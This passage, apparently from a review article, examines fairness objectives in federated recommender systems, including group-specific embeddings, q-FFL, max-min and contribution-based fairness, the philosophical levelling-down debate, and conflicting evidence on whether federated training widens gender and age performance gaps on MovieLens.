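The result is a separate set of item embeddings for each group. In an appendix, Ding and colleagues describe a simpler way to get the same averages. Each man adds a block of zeros after his upload, and each woman adds one before hers. The server adds up these double-length lists, and the men read the first half of the total while the women read the second. This is orthogonal aggregation with the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). They rejected it only because masking zeros takes less computation, so a device's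 power use could reveal the user's gender. The encoding protects privacy, and any improvement in the recommendations comes from separating the groups.

Suppose the user who uploaded (+0.15, +0.30) for a film in the first section's example is the only man in the round, and the user who uploaded (−0.05, −0.10) is the only woman. Each group's copy of the film then moves by that group's full upload. The model predicts 4.82 stars for the man, whose true rating is 5, compared with 4.26 under a plain average and 3.74 under the penalty at $\lambda$ = 0.5. In a real round, many other men's uploads would also move the men's copy.

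Separating two groups doubles how many numbers each device sends, and separating five age bands would multiply it by five. To offset the doubling, Ding and colleagues round each number to 16 bits instead of 32, which hardly affected accuracy in their test. Masking the numbers for secure aggregation undoes much of that saving, because each masked number must be long enough to hold the total over all users. With 6,040 users, the total of their 16-bit numbers can need 29 bits.

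The more serious drawback of separate embeddings is that each learns from less data. In MovieLens-1M, an embedding trained on everyone uses an average of 270 ratings per film, while a women's embedding uses about 66 and a men's about 203. Separation removes the men's influence on the women's embedding, but leaves it with about three quarters fewer ratings per film, and the men's with a quarter fewer. If the two groups have similar tastes, this can leave either one worse off. In the tests by Ding and colleagues, both groups did better than with plain averaging. But MovieLens is a fairly easy case, because its minority is large and every user has rated at least 20 films. A group of 120 people who each rated 20 of the 3,706 films would supply less than one rating per film on average.

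Ding and colleagues admit that a small group's model is likely to be under-fitted, which means that it has had too little data to learn the patterns. They suggest letting each group borrow from the other after every round:

$$\Theta_m \leftarrow (1-\gamma)\,\Theta_m+\gamma\,\Theta_w \qquad\qquad \Theta_w \leftarrow (1-\gamma)\,\Theta_w+\gamma\,\Theta_m$$

$\Theta_m$ and $\Theta_w$ are the men's and women's averages, and the blending coefficient $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. If one number in a film's embedding is 1.65 for men and 1.45 for women, setting $\gamma$ to 0.2 changes them to 1.61 and 1.49.

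At $\gamma$ = 0.5 both become 1.55, and the two groups share a single model again. Women would then have 50% of the weight, close to the 54% they have under the penalty at $\lambda$ = 0.5 while men are ahead, so the two camps' methods can give the groups nearly the same weights. No single value of $\gamma$ reproduces plain averaging, since men would need $\gamma$ = 0.28 and women $\gamma$ = 0.72. A single coefficient also makes both groups borrow equally, although the smaller group needs to borrow more.

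Ding and colleagues tried different values of $\gamma$ on their three datasets and found that blending did little to improve the recommendations. They suspect that interference between the groups matters more than what the groups have in common. They proposed blending for scarce data or extreme imbalance but did not test it in those cases, so it is unknown whether the method can serve a very small group.

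### The levelling-down objection

The complaint against the penalty belongs to an older argument in moral philosophy, which Parfit (1995) named the Levelling Down Objection in *Equality or Priority?*. He aimed it at the view that inequality is bad in itself. If that view is right, removing inequality is always in one way better, however it happens. Blinding everyone who can see would be in one way better, even if it did nothing for people who are already blind. Many people find that impossible to believe.

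Parfit points out that few people who value equality think it is the only thing that matters, so they can agree that blinding the sighted would be terrible overall. The objection must therefore be that blinding them would not be good in any way.

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, apply the levelling-down objection to software. Most methods in the field define fairness as a smaller difference between groups, and many reduce that difference by making some or all groups worse off. In one of their examples, a cancer screening system could equalise its detection rates by missing more cancers in the group it serves best, without finding any more in the other group. They count harm to one group as levelling down only if it is not causally linked to the other group's gain, so the move from losses of 0.50 and 0.60 to 0.54 and 0.56 could be a legitimate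 trade.

The group gap can't distinguish a trade from levelling down, because it is zero whether both groups have an NDCG@10 of 0.40 or 0.30. Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2022), in *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?*, connect this kind of problem to the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They argue that fairness measures are especially prone to this, and that enforcing one can harm the people its designers wanted to protect.

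Mittelstadt and colleagues propose setting a minimum level of performance for every group. Suppose recommendations have an NDCG@10 of 0.40 for men and 0.30 for women. Lowering the men's score to 0.30 would close the gap, but meeting a minimum of 0.35 would require better recommendations for women.

Parfit's Priority View is another way to care about people who do badly without valuing equality as such. It holds that benefiting people matters more the worse off they are, whether or not anyone else is doing better. Parfit compares this to people high on a mountain, who would find it just as hard to breathe if nobody lived lower down.

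The Priority View can support the penalty's trade-offs but never levelling down. When the losses go from 0.50 and 0.60 to 0.54 and 0.56, the 4,331 men's losses rise by 173 in total and the 1,709 women's fall by 68. Someone who takes the Priority View would accept this if an improvement for the women counted slightly more than two and a half times as much as an equal one for the men. On MovieLens-100K, PPOA raised both groups' scores but left a wider gap than plain averaging. A prioritarian would consider this simply an improvement, while someone who thinks inequality is bad in itself would also consider it worse in one respect.

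### Whether equality matters in itself

Temkin defends the idea that inequality is bad in itself. He thinks it is unfair for some people to be worse off than others through no fault or choice of their own, and that this unfairness is bad even when removing it benefits nobody. He traces the force of the levelling-down objection to what he calls the Slogan, the principle that one situation can't be worse than another if it is worse for no one. The Slogan seems so obvious that people seldom argue for it.

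Temkin rejects the claim that something can be bad only if it is bad for someone. He appeals mainly to justice in proportion to what people deserve, which Parfit considers his best example. Many people would think it bad if the worst mass murderers fared better than the kindest saints, even if this was bad for none of them. If that is right, inequality could also be bad without being bad for anyone. Temkin accepts the implications of his view, including that a world in which everyone is blind is in one respect better than one in which only some people are, though he doesn't think anyone should bring such a world about.

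Parfit concluded that the levelling-down objection has "great force" but is not decisive. He also described a moderate position, using numbers for how well off people are. Moderates think it is better for half the population to be at 100 and half at 200 than for everyone to be at 100, since nobody loses. But they may think it is worse for half to be at 70 and half at 200 than for everyone to be at 100, although the total is higher. For recommenders, moderates would reject a levelled-down model but could still accept a penalty that reduces performance for men by more than it improves performance for women. Parfit (2012) later argued that the moderate position does not fully answer the objection, because moderates still have to say that levelling down is good in one way, and a theory that gives the wrong reasons is mistaken even if its overall verdicts are right.

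This dispute matters less to engineers than to philosophers, because neither Temkin nor the moderates would choose the model with losses of 0.59 and 0.60 over the one with 0.50 and 0.60. In practice, they differ from their critics in how much overall accuracy they would give up for a narrower gap between groups.

A more practical defence of equality is based on the effects of a particular inequality. O'Neill, in *What Should Egalitarians Believe?*, argues that nobody can say where principles of equality apply without first explaining the different ways inequality can be bad. A man's excellent film recommendations take nothing from a woman, but job openings are limited. If a recommender shows men the most suitable openings sooner, women have less chance of getting them, even if their own lists are no worse than before. Lowering the men's accuracy would then help women find work, although the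 women's NDCG@10 would stay the same, so a change that looks like levelling down in the scores might not be levelling down in its effects on people.

### Plain training as a starting point

The penalty holds men back only relative to the model they would have had without it. Mittelstadt and colleagues point out that ordinary training for accuracy also contains value judgements. On MovieLens-1M, men have 72% of the influence on the shared embeddings if the server weights all users equally, 75% if it weights them by number of ratings, and 50% if it weights the two groups equally. Engineers have to choose one of these weightings, and the same result for men can be a loss compared with one and a gain compared with another.

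Parfit also doubts that an existing distribution deserves special protection. He imagines a gust of wind scattering resources unequally just as people are about to share them equally. Even if nobody has to justify what the wind did, a company that runs a recommender is responsible for how it averages the updates. On one view Parfit describes, when someone is responsible for a distribution, equality is the default and giving some people more than others needs a reason. Mittelstadt and colleagues themselves allow that levelling down is sometimes justified, including when it creates a baseline "not based on male privilege".

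This reply answers the objection that the penalty takes away something men were entitled to. It doesn't justify choosing a model that serves men worse than another available model would and serves women no better, because that comparison doesn't depend on either group's starting point.

Another baseline is the performance each group would get from its own data alone, which separate averages provide. By this standard, plain averaging holds women back if they would do better on their own, and the penalty wrongs men only if they would do better without the women's data. This baseline also favours men, because the larger group has more ratings to train on, so it is less neutral than it might seem. Whether men are entitled to that advantage depends on whether people who supply more data have earned better recommendations.

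## The case for targets other than equality between groups

A third camp doubts that equality between groups is the right target. Some think that people who supply more useful data have earned better recommendations. Others want similar quality for every individual user, regardless of group. Still others want the worst-served group to do as well as possible, however much better the other groups do.

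A small example shows how these views differ. Suppose a film service has two active users and two occasional ones, and its engineers have trained three models. The table gives the NDCG@10 each user would get under each model.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First active user | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| Second active user | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| First occasional user | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
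| Second occasional user | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Average of all four | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| Average of the worse-served group | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Gap between the groups | 0.30 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Standard deviation over users | 0.15 | 0 | 0.06 |

Engineers who want similar quality for every user would choose Model 2, which has no spread in quality. Engineers who want quality to follow contribution would choose Model 1, where active users get better quality and users who contribute alike get the same quality. Engineers who put the worst-served group first would choose Model 3, because occasional users average 0.36 there.

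The equal-performance penalty could favor any of the three models, depending on its weight $\lambda$. If engineers score each model by its average performance minus $\lambda$ times the performance gap between groups, Model 1 scores highest when $\lambda$ is below 0.2, Model 3 when it is between 0.2 and 0.9, and Model 2 when it is above 0.9.

### Similar quality on every device

The idea of evening out quality across devices is older than its use in recommenders. Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019), in *Agnostic Federated Learning*, worried that the people who train a model may differ from the people who use it. In one of their examples, most of the training data come from expensive phones that software engineers tend to own, while most of the eventual users have other phones. Since nobody knows the eventual mix of users, they train for the worst possible mix. That amounts to minimising the loss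 of whichever client is doing worst:

$$\min_w \max_k L_k(w)$$

Here $w$ is the shared model and $L_k$ is its average loss on client $k$'s data. When there are very many clients, each has too little data for $L_k$ to be reliable, so Mohri and colleagues recommend using clusters of clients as the units instead.

Li, Sanjabi and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Resource Allocation in Federated Learning*, found this too rigid, and pointed out that its inventors had tested it on only two or three devices at a time. They borrowed a formula that engineers use to share out capacity in wireless networks:

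$$\min_w \sum_k \frac{p_k}{q+1}\,L_k(w)^{q+1}$$

The weight $p_k$ is client $k$'s usual share in the average. Each client's gradient is also multiplied by $L_k^q$, where $L_k$ is its loss, so a larger $q$ gives more weight to clients with high loss. At $q$ = 0 this is plain averaging. At $q$ = 1 a client with a loss of 0.60 counts 1.2 times as much as one with a loss of 0.50, and at $q$ = 5 it counts 2.5 times as much. As $q$ grows very large, the client with the highest loss dominates and the formula approaches that of Mohri and colleagues.

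On data from a network of vehicle sensors, setting $q$ to 5 raised accuracy on the worst tenth of devices from 43.0% to 69.9%. Accuracy on the best tenth fell from 95.7% to 94.0%, and average accuracy hardly changed. Li and colleagues cut the variance in accuracy between devices by 45% on average across their datasets, while average accuracy stayed similar.

"Fair Resource Allocation in Federated Learning" presents its q-FFL objective as a way to make performance more uniform, but rejects identical accuracy as a goal because clients hold such different data. The objective never compares one client with another. Each client's term depends only on that client's own loss, and an improvement counts for more the higher that loss is. This is almost exactly Parfit's Priority View, so greater uniformity is a by-product.

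Zhu, Si and colleagues (2022), in *Cali3F*, brought the idea to federated recommenders. They call one model fairer than another if the standard deviation of NDCG over the $K$ devices is smaller:

$$\text{std}\big(\{\text{NDCG}_k(w_1)\}_{k=1}^{K}\big) < \text{std}\big(\{\text{NDCG}_k(w_2)\}_{k=1}^{K}\big)$$

Their recommender scores each user-film pair with a small neural network, and they narrow the spread by giving each cluster of similar users its own version of that network. Everyone still shares one set of item embeddings. A round works like this:

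1. The server sorts users into clusters and picks a few "delegates" from each.
2. The delegates train the shared network and their cluster's network on their own histories.
3. The server updates the delegates' user embeddings, and moves those of the other users in a cluster by a reduced version of the delegates' average change.
4. The server updates each cluster's network, then sorts the users again by their new embeddings.

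If $v$ is a cluster's network, $w$ the shared one, $g$ the delegates' average gradient and $\eta$ the step size, the update in the last step is:

$$v \leftarrow v - \eta\left(g + \varphi\,\|g\|\,\frac{v-w}{\|v-w\|}\right)$$

The second term pulls the cluster's network back towards the shared one. If the gradient has length 0.4 and $\varphi$ is 0.5, the pull has length 0.2, however far apart the two networks are. Without this term, the network of a cluster with little data could drift away from the shared one. The method weakens privacy, because the server has to hold every user's embedding to sort users into clusters.

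On MovieLens-1M, Cali3F reduced the standard deviation from 0.38 under plain averaging to 0.33. Average quality also improved, with the best NDCG@10 rising from 0.37 to 0.41. Ditto, which trains a personal model for every client, also reached a standard deviation of 0.33, but it took 34.5 minutes of simulated training to get close to its best accuracy, compared with 3.4 minutes for Cali3F.

Much of that spread is probably luck, though. Zhu and colleagues hid one film per user, so a user scores 0 if the film is not on the recommended list and at least 0.29 if it is. Under plain averaging, about 60% of users had a hit. Even if every user had the same 60% chance, the standard deviation would have been at least 0.30. With Cali3F, 72% of users had a hit, and the same calculation gives a minimum of 0.26. This minimum fell by about as much as the measured spread did, so the higher hit ratio alone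 could explain the improvement.

The standard deviation over users also barely reflects differences between groups. Ding and colleagues found an NDCG@10 gap of 0.0234 between men and women on MovieLens-1M. With a standard deviation of 0.33, that gap would account for about 0.1% of the variance, and closing or doubling it would leave the standard deviation at 0.33 to two decimal places.

Uniformity can also be achieved by levelling down. In the example, Model 2 is perfectly uniform, but three of the four users do better under Model 3 and nobody does worse. *FAIRVAR* (2025) avoids this by comparing only models whose average loss is within a set tolerance of the best achievable. Applied to average NDCG@10 with a tolerance of 0.05, that rule would exclude Model 2 and select Model 3 because it has less spread than Model 1.

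Clustering can make performance less even across clients. *Few-for-Many Personalized Federated Learning* (2026) reports scores for evenness across clients on a collection of medical images, where 1 means perfectly even. A method that assigns each client to one cluster scored 0.873, plain averaging scored 0.945, and a method that lets clients draw on several shared models scored 0.958. Nobody seems to have made the same comparison for recommenders, but a user with mixed tastes is easy to put in the wrong cluster.

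### Quality in line with contribution

Zhang, Fang and Sun (2027), in *Aligning Performance with Contribution*, argue that users supply data as well as receive recommendations. If a service gives its heaviest contributors worse recommendations to match everyone else's, they may stop contributing, which would make recommendations worse for all users. They add that people can't change their race or gender to get better service, but they can contribute more.

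Their system, CPFR, runs on a central server. It first trains an ordinary recommender and gives each user a score:

$$C_u = \tfrac{1}{3}\left(\text{Vol}_u + \text{Align}_u + \text{Grad}_u\right)$$

$\text{Vol}_u$ is the length of the user's history. $\text{Align}_u$ is minus the user's average training loss, so it is high when the model fits the user's choices. $\text{Grad}_u$ is the average size of the gradients those choices produce, which indicates how strongly they affect the model's updates. All three are standardised, so a value of 1 means one standard deviation above the average user.

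CPFR then sorts users into groups by score, 20 of them on MovieLens-1M, and asks for two things. A group that contributes more should get recommendations at least as good as a group that contributes less, and users within a group should get similar quality. Writing $\bar\ell_j$ for the average training loss of group $j$, with group 1 the highest contributors, the term for the first requirement is:

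$$\sum_{j=1}^{J-1}\max\left(0,\ \bar\ell_j-\bar\ell_{j+1}\right)$$

If three groups have losses of 0.50, 0.55 and 0.52, and the second contributes more than the third, the term is 0.03 because the second group's loss is higher by that amount. The term is zero when all the losses are equal, so the service does not have to favour groups that contribute more. It only has to avoid serving them worse.

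Zhang, Fang and Sun support the incentive claim with a game between identical users. Each user chooses how much data to contribute, and contributing is a burden to them. More data raises the system's total performance with diminishing returns, and the paper compares rules for dividing that performance among users. Suppose 100 users each contribute one unit, and total performance is the square root of total data, which gives 10. Under equal shares, a user who contributes a second unit raises their share by 0.0005. Under shares in proportion to contribution, the increase is 0.099, about 200 times as much. They prove that the proportional rule always leads to more data and better overall performance.

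The game's setup partly builds in its conclusion. Half of the 0.099 comes out of other people's shares, but recommendation quality isn't a fixed stock that the service divides up, and one user's longer history can improve a film's embedding for everyone. The users are also identical, so they all contribute the same amount and get the same quality, and the game can't show what happens to people who have less to contribute.

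The effect was modest in the experiments. CPFR measures how closely recommendation quality matches users' contributions, where 1 is a perfect match and 0.5 is no relation. With a standard neural recommender on MovieLens-1M, CPFR rose from 0.63 to 0.67 and NDCG@10 fell from 0.395 to 0.393. On MovieLens-100K, CPFR rose from 0.49 to 0.56, which is within the variation between repeated runs, and NDCG@10 fell from 0.363 to 0.346. The starting value of 0.49 means that heavy contributors to MovieLens-100K weren't getting better recommendations than light ones before any adjustment.

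The loss in recommendation quality grows with the fairness weights. Zhang, Fang and Sun tried 100 combinations of weights on MovieLens-100K with another recommender. NDCG@10 peaked at 0.344 with almost no weight on fairness, and strong weights cut it by roughly 5% to 10%.

In federated systems, users who protect their privacy more can contribute less to the shared model. A user's privacy budget sets how much random noise the device adds to its upload, and a smaller budget means more noise. In *Fairness-aware federated recommender design with heterogeneous privacy budgets*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) worry about free riders, who set a tiny budget, upload almost pure noise and still receive the model that others trained.

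In FFRec, a system by Hu and colleagues, fairness means that users who can contribute more get more chances to take part in training. Finding the best set of participants exactly is too hard, so the server uses an approximation that guarantees at least 39% of the best achievable value. Because this target concerns influence over the model, the reported gains in fairness don't measure whether women and men get equally good lists. The target also means that people who want more privacy have less influence on the shared embeddings.

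The main objection to rewarding contribution is that people with few interactions may be the ones the service already fails. Someone who gets poor recommendations uses the service less, which lowers their score, and the low score then makes poor recommendations acceptable. The $\text{Align}_u$ part makes this worse because it rewards users whom the model already predicts well, so a woman with unusual tastes would score lower for having them. $\text{Grad}_u$ has the opposite effect, because badly predicted choices tend to produce larger gradients, but the two may not cancel. Women in MovieLens-1M have rated fewer films than men on average, so a score based partly on volume would tend to place them lower.

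Zhang, Fang and Sun accept much of this. They write that sparse activity may reflect a new account, limited access or a privacy choice, and that their principle should complement protection for groups such as women. They also write that low contributors should never fall below a reasonable quality floor, but their training loss includes no such floor.

Contribution is also hard to measure. The standard tool is the Shapley value, which credits each participant with the average improvement they bring across all possible joining orders. *FedRandom* (2026) describes evidence that estimates of this value are unstable in federated learning. CPFR's score is simpler, but according to the paper it depends on the model and doesn't measure what a user is entitled to. In a federated system, users' devices would have to report the inputs to this score, and a user could exaggerate them.

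### Priority to the worst-off group

The remaining target ignores the gap and looks only at the group with the highest average loss:

$$\min_\theta \max_g L_g(\theta)$$

Max-min fairness applies the formula of Mohri and colleagues to groups instead of clients, a use they suggested themselves. Many researchers trace the idea to the philosopher John Rawls, who held that inequalities are acceptable only if they benefit the worst off. *Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2022) describes the corresponding measure as one that accepts inequalities and raises the minimum. According to *Bridging Jensen Gap for Max-Min Group Fairness Optimization in Recommendation*, max-min fairness is a common training objective in recommenders that aim for fairness.

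The target is closely related to the equal-performance penalty. Take MovieLens-1M, where men are 72% of the users, and suppose they are better served. If the recommendation loss is an average over users, the penalised loss at $\lambda$ = 0.72 is:

$$0.72\,L_m + 0.28\,L_w + 0.72\,(L_w - L_m) = L_w$$

At this setting, everything except the women's loss cancels, so the penalized objective is equivalent to the worst-off target as long as men have the lower loss. A smaller $\lambda$ gives a compromise between the worst-off target and average accuracy. With a larger $\lambda$, worse predictions for men improve the objective, which never happens with the worst-off target.

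Li and colleagues tested the method of Mohri and colleagues on census data, with people with and without a doctorate as the two groups. Accuracy rose from 69.9% to 73.0% for people with a doctorate, the worse-served group, and fell from 83.3% to 82.6% for everyone else. The formula with $q$ raised the doctorate group's accuracy slightly more, to as much as 74.4%. *Minimax Demographic Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (2022) covers the harder case where each group's members are scattered over many clients. Its method gave the worst group the best result in every federated setting tested, on two datasets about people and two of images. Methods that only favour badly served clients, including the one with $q$, helped in some settings but never matched its results for the worst group.

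Those are classification tasks. For recommenders, Togashi, Oka and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Collaborative Filtering*, put badly served individuals first in a centralised system. Their reason is commercial: dissatisfied users leave, and a service that trains for the average doesn't see it coming. This is nearly the reverse of Zhang, Fang and Sun's worry that the heavy contributors will give up. Togashi and colleagues minimise the average loss over the worst-served share $\alpha$ of users, which they compute as:

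$$\min_{\theta,\,\xi}\ \xi + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\ \ell_u(\theta)-\xi)\big]$$

Here $\ell_u$ is user $u$'s loss and $\xi$ is a cut-off. Suppose ten users have losses of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and $\alpha$ is 0.3. With the cut-off at 0.7, two users exceed it, by 0.1 and 0.2. The average excess over all ten is 0.03, so the formula gives 0.7 + 0.03/0.3 = 0.8, the average of the three largest losses. Training alternates between finding the cut-off and refitting the embeddings with most of the weight on users above it. *Equity by Design?* (2026) applies the same formula to groups. With five age bands, it could target the average loss of the two worst-served bands, which makes the result depend less on any single band.

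Putting the worst-off first can greatly increase everyone else's losses. Mohri and colleagues describe two clients who must share a single prediction. One client's outcome is always "yes", and the other's is "yes" half the time. Plain training predicts "yes" with a probability of 75%, and the clients' losses are 0.29 and 0.84. Minimising the worse of the two losses lowers the prediction to 50%, and both losses become 0.69. They use the case to show how far plain training can be from the best worst-case result. However, the first client's loss more than doubles to reduce the second's by 0.14. Someone who takes the Priority View could refuse that trade, since the view gives extra weight to the worse off but still gives some weight to everyone else.

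Maximizing the worst group's score doesn't quite rule out levelling down. *Federated Fairness without Access to Sensitive Groups* (2024) calls this approach the "no-harm" route to equal errors, because it doesn't make other groups worse off without justification. Strictly, that needs an extra rule. A model with group scores of 0.40 and 0.30 ties with one that scores 0.30 for both groups, so engineers have to specify that the first is better. Some measures even reward levelling down. *Achieving Distributive Justice in Federated Learning via Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) measures how much each client gains over plain averaging, then subtracts the other clients' average gain from the gain of the client with the noisiest data. If that client gains nothing and all the others lose five points, the method scores plus five.

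Ignoring the gap is also harder to defend when people compete for what the service recommends, such as jobs. If a job recommender raised women's NDCG@10 from 0.30 to 0.31 and men's from 0.40 to 0.60, this would count as progress under the worst-off target, although the men's gain could leave women with fewer jobs.

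## Where the gap comes from, and whether federated training widens it

The evidence conflicts on whether federated training contributes to the performance gap between user groups. Liu and colleagues found that moving training onto users' devices nearly removed the gap. Kaur, Gujar and Jain found that it widened the gap, in *Towards Fairness in Provably Communication-Efficient Federated Recommender Systems*. Both teams attribute their result to the server's averaging of users' uploads.

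### Two opposite findings

Liu and colleagues compared federated matrix factorisation with a centralised version. Whether they grouped users by gender, age or activity, the performance gap between groups was usually far smaller in the federated model, and close to zero. They think this is partly because the server gives every user equal weight, which makes performance more even across users.

Kaur and colleagues trained FedRec, a federated matrix factorisation model that predicts star ratings, and found a much larger gap between user groups than in centralised matrix factorisation. The gap hardly changed when only a random 35% of users took part in each round. In response, they built RS-FairFRS, which corrects the shared model using a small dataset on the server. The table shows FedRec's RMSE for each group.

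| Group | MovieLens-1M | MovieLens-100K |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.891 | 0.892 |
| Women | 0.919 | 0.935 |
| Adults | 0.895 | 0.957 |
| Under 18 | 1.008 | 0.885 |

In Kaur and colleagues' MovieLens-100K results, as printed, 54 minors got better predictions than 889 adults, which contradicts their statement that the smaller group always had the larger errors.

The two age figures for MovieLens-100K are probably swapped. The error over all users should be the same whether they are split by gender or by age. On MovieLens-1M, weighting each group's error by its size gives 0.899 for both splits. On MovieLens-100K, the gender figures imply an overall error of 0.905, while the age figures imply 0.953 as printed and 0.889 if swapped. The swapped result is closer but still doesn't match.

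### How the experiments differ

The two teams used different losses and different measures of the gap. Kaur and colleagues trained on squared errors in star ratings and measured the gap as the difference between the groups' average squared errors. They kept the sign and treated a lower number as fairer, so a model that served women much better than men would count as fairer than one that served them equally. Liu and colleagues used the absolute difference in training loss, which has a different weakness.

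If the model scores a film the user chose higher by $x$ than one the user didn't choose, the loss for that pair is:

$$-\ln\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

An untrained model gives both films about the same score, so $x$ is near 0 and the loss is about 0.69 for everyone. The gap therefore starts near zero and can open only as the model learns. Suppose a centralised model has reduced the average loss to 0.30 for men and 0.36 for women, while a federated model has reduced it to 0.50 and 0.52. The federated gap is a third as large, but the federated model is worse for both groups.

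Something like this may have happened, because Liu and colleagues report that their federated model was less accurate than the centralised one. Federated training doesn't have to reduce accuracy that much. *Graph Federated Learning for Personalized Privacy Recommendation* (Na, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports an HR@10 of 67.9% for federated matrix factorisation on MovieLens-1M and 68.8% for the centralised version. On MovieLens-100K the federated model was slightly ahead, at 65.0% against 64.4%. The paper doesn't break the results down by gender or age, but comparing gaps between two models this close in accuracy would be much fairer.

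Equal weights could explain a smaller gap for some groupings. Under the more common weighting by length of history that Mi and colleagues describe, with $n_u$ interactions for user $u$, $n$ in total and an average loss of $L_u$ for that user, training minimises:

$$\sum_u \frac{n_u}{n}\,L_u$$

Federated training that weights users by their number of interactions minimises the average loss over all interactions, which is also what a centralised system usually minimises. The objective therefore gives no reason to expect a different gap. Weighting users equally shifts the objective towards people with short histories. Xuan, Sanderson and colleagues report in *Evaluating and Addressing Fairness Across User Groups in Negative Sampling* (2025) that the most active quarter of MovieLens-1M users supply 64% of the interactions. With equal weights they would have 25% of the influence, which could narrow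 an activity gap considerably. Men's influence would fall only from 75% to 72%, which is too little to close a gender gap.

Liu and colleagues describe their centralised comparison model as training user by user, just like the federated one. If both models weight users equally, the weighting can't explain why their gaps differ.

The averaging that Kaur and colleagues blame doesn't clearly favour men either. For each film, their server averages the updates from everyone who rated it, while a centralised system adds up the same terms without dividing. If 200 men and 50 women rated a film, men supply 80% of the terms in both systems.

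One of FedRec's privacy measures is a likelier cause. To hide which films a user has rated, the device makes up ratings for other films, two for every real one. It uses the user's average rating at first and may later switch to the model's own predictions. Centralised training doesn't need these made-up ratings. In MovieLens-1M, the average film gets about 430 of them. Only a tenth of the ratings are then real for a film with 50 real ratings in the training data, compared with more than three quarters for a film with 1,500. Mi and colleagues warn that too many made-up interactions reduce accuracy. The harm would mainly affect people who like rarely rated films, so the gap would widen for women and minors if they like such films more often than others do. Kaur and colleagues didn't test FedRec without the made-up ratings.

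Neither experiment isolates the effect of federated training. Ding and colleagues found a clear gender gap on MovieLens-1M in the quality of the lists recommended after plain federated training. They didn't train a centralised model, so we can't tell whether the gap would have been smaller without federation.

### Fewer users

Being outnumbered costs a minority nothing if its tastes match the majority's, so numbers matter only together with differences in taste.

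Yao and Huang (2017), in *Beyond Parity*, simulated a course recommender to separate two ways data can be unbalanced. They invented 400 students of four types: women who like science courses, women who don't, men who do and men who don't. The 300 courses fell into three categories: science, courses that appeal to most women and courses that appeal to most men. A student had an 80% chance of liking a course that suited their type and a 20% chance of liking any other.

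In the balanced version, each type made up a quarter of the students and rated 40% of the courses in every category. Yao and Huang then introduced two distortions:

- **Population imbalance.** Women who don't like science and men who do each made up 40% of the students. The other two types made up 10% each.
- **Observation bias.** The types rated different categories at different rates. For example, men who don't like science rated half of the science courses, while women who don't like it rated a fifth. In real services this can feed on itself, because people rarely rate things that nobody has recommended to them.

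They trained ordinary matrix factorisation on the ratings and compared its predictions for the other courses with the students' true preferences. The overall error and four measures of how the model's errors differed between women and men were all lowest with balanced data, higher with observation bias, higher again with population imbalance and highest with both.

The simulation supports the claim that a model does worse when some combinations of tastes are rare, and that this can open a gap between two groups of equal size. Women were half of the students in every version. The population imbalance changed the mix of tastes within each gender, so that only one woman in five liked science. The results therefore don't show that a model serves a group worse because it is outnumbered.

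The errors that Kaur and colleagues measured on MovieLens-1M fit the explanation that a group does worse because it has fewer users. Minors are 4% of the users and had an RMSE 0.113 higher than adults, while women are 28% and had an RMSE 0.028 higher than men. But minors may also have more distinctive tastes. On MovieLens-100K, where women are 29% of the users, Ding and colleagues found that women did as well as men.

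### Shorter histories

In a federated recommender, a device has to fit its user's embedding to that user's history alone. Ding and colleagues use embeddings of 32 numbers. Twenty film ratings give 20 equations for 32 unknowns, so many different embeddings fit the ratings perfectly but make different predictions for films the user hasn't rated. With 200 ratings, the embeddings that fit well differ much less in their predictions.

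Xuan and colleagues divided the users of four centralised recommenders into quarters by activity. On MovieLens-1M, Amazon beauty products and the book site Book Crossing, the most active quarter had an NDCG up to 60% above the average, and the other three were all below it. On Pinterest, where activity is more even, the quarters did almost equally well. The table shows how much of the data the least and most active quarters supply. Its last column gives the spread in recall for matrix factorisation, measured as the standard deviation of the four quarters' scores divided by their mean.

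| Dataset | Least active quarter | Most active quarter | Spread in recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M | 5% | 64% | 0.31 |
| Amazon beauty products | 12% | 51% | 0.26 |
| Book Crossing | 3% | 80% | 0.08 |

Uneven activity may contribute to a gap, but it doesn't determine its size. Xuan and colleagues conclude that more uneven data mean a larger gap, but their recall figures don't support this, because Book Crossing has the most uneven activity and by far the smallest spread. They also cite a study that found worse recommendations for users with long histories.

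Short histories probably explain little of the gender gap on MovieLens-1M. Women in the dataset rated 144 films on average and men 174, both far more than 32.

### Different tastes

Ding and colleagues list the films that each gender likes most and find that the two lists differ by up to nearly half. Yao and Huang compare five MovieLens-1M genres in which the genders behave differently.

| Genre | Ratings per woman | Ratings per man | Women's average rating | Men's average rating |
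|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romance | 54.8 | 37.0 | 3.64 | 3.55 |
| Musical | 15.0 | 10.8 | 3.79 | 3.58 |
| Action | 52.0 | 83.0 | 3.45 | 3.45 |
| Science fiction | 31.2 | 50.5 | 3.42 | 3.44 |
| Crime | 17.5 | 23.9 | 3.65 | 3.68 |

Men rated 60% more action films than women did, but both gave them the same average rating. Except for musicals, men and women differ much more in which films they rate than in how many stars they give them. A system that predicts choices may therefore be more prone to a gender gap than one that predicts ratings.

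A difference in tastes between groups can create a gap even without any other imbalance. In another simulation, *Equal Experience in Recommender Systems* (2022) varied how much the true preferences of two groups differed while keeping the chance of observing a rating the same for both. The recommendations became less fair as this difference grew. The paper calls the difference in preferences "population imbalance" and does not use the term to mean a difference in the number of users.

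Ding and colleagues trained separate item embeddings for men and women, then swapped them between the two groups. Overall NDCG@10 on MovieLens-100K fell by 28.62%, which they take as evidence that the embeddings had captured each group's preferences.

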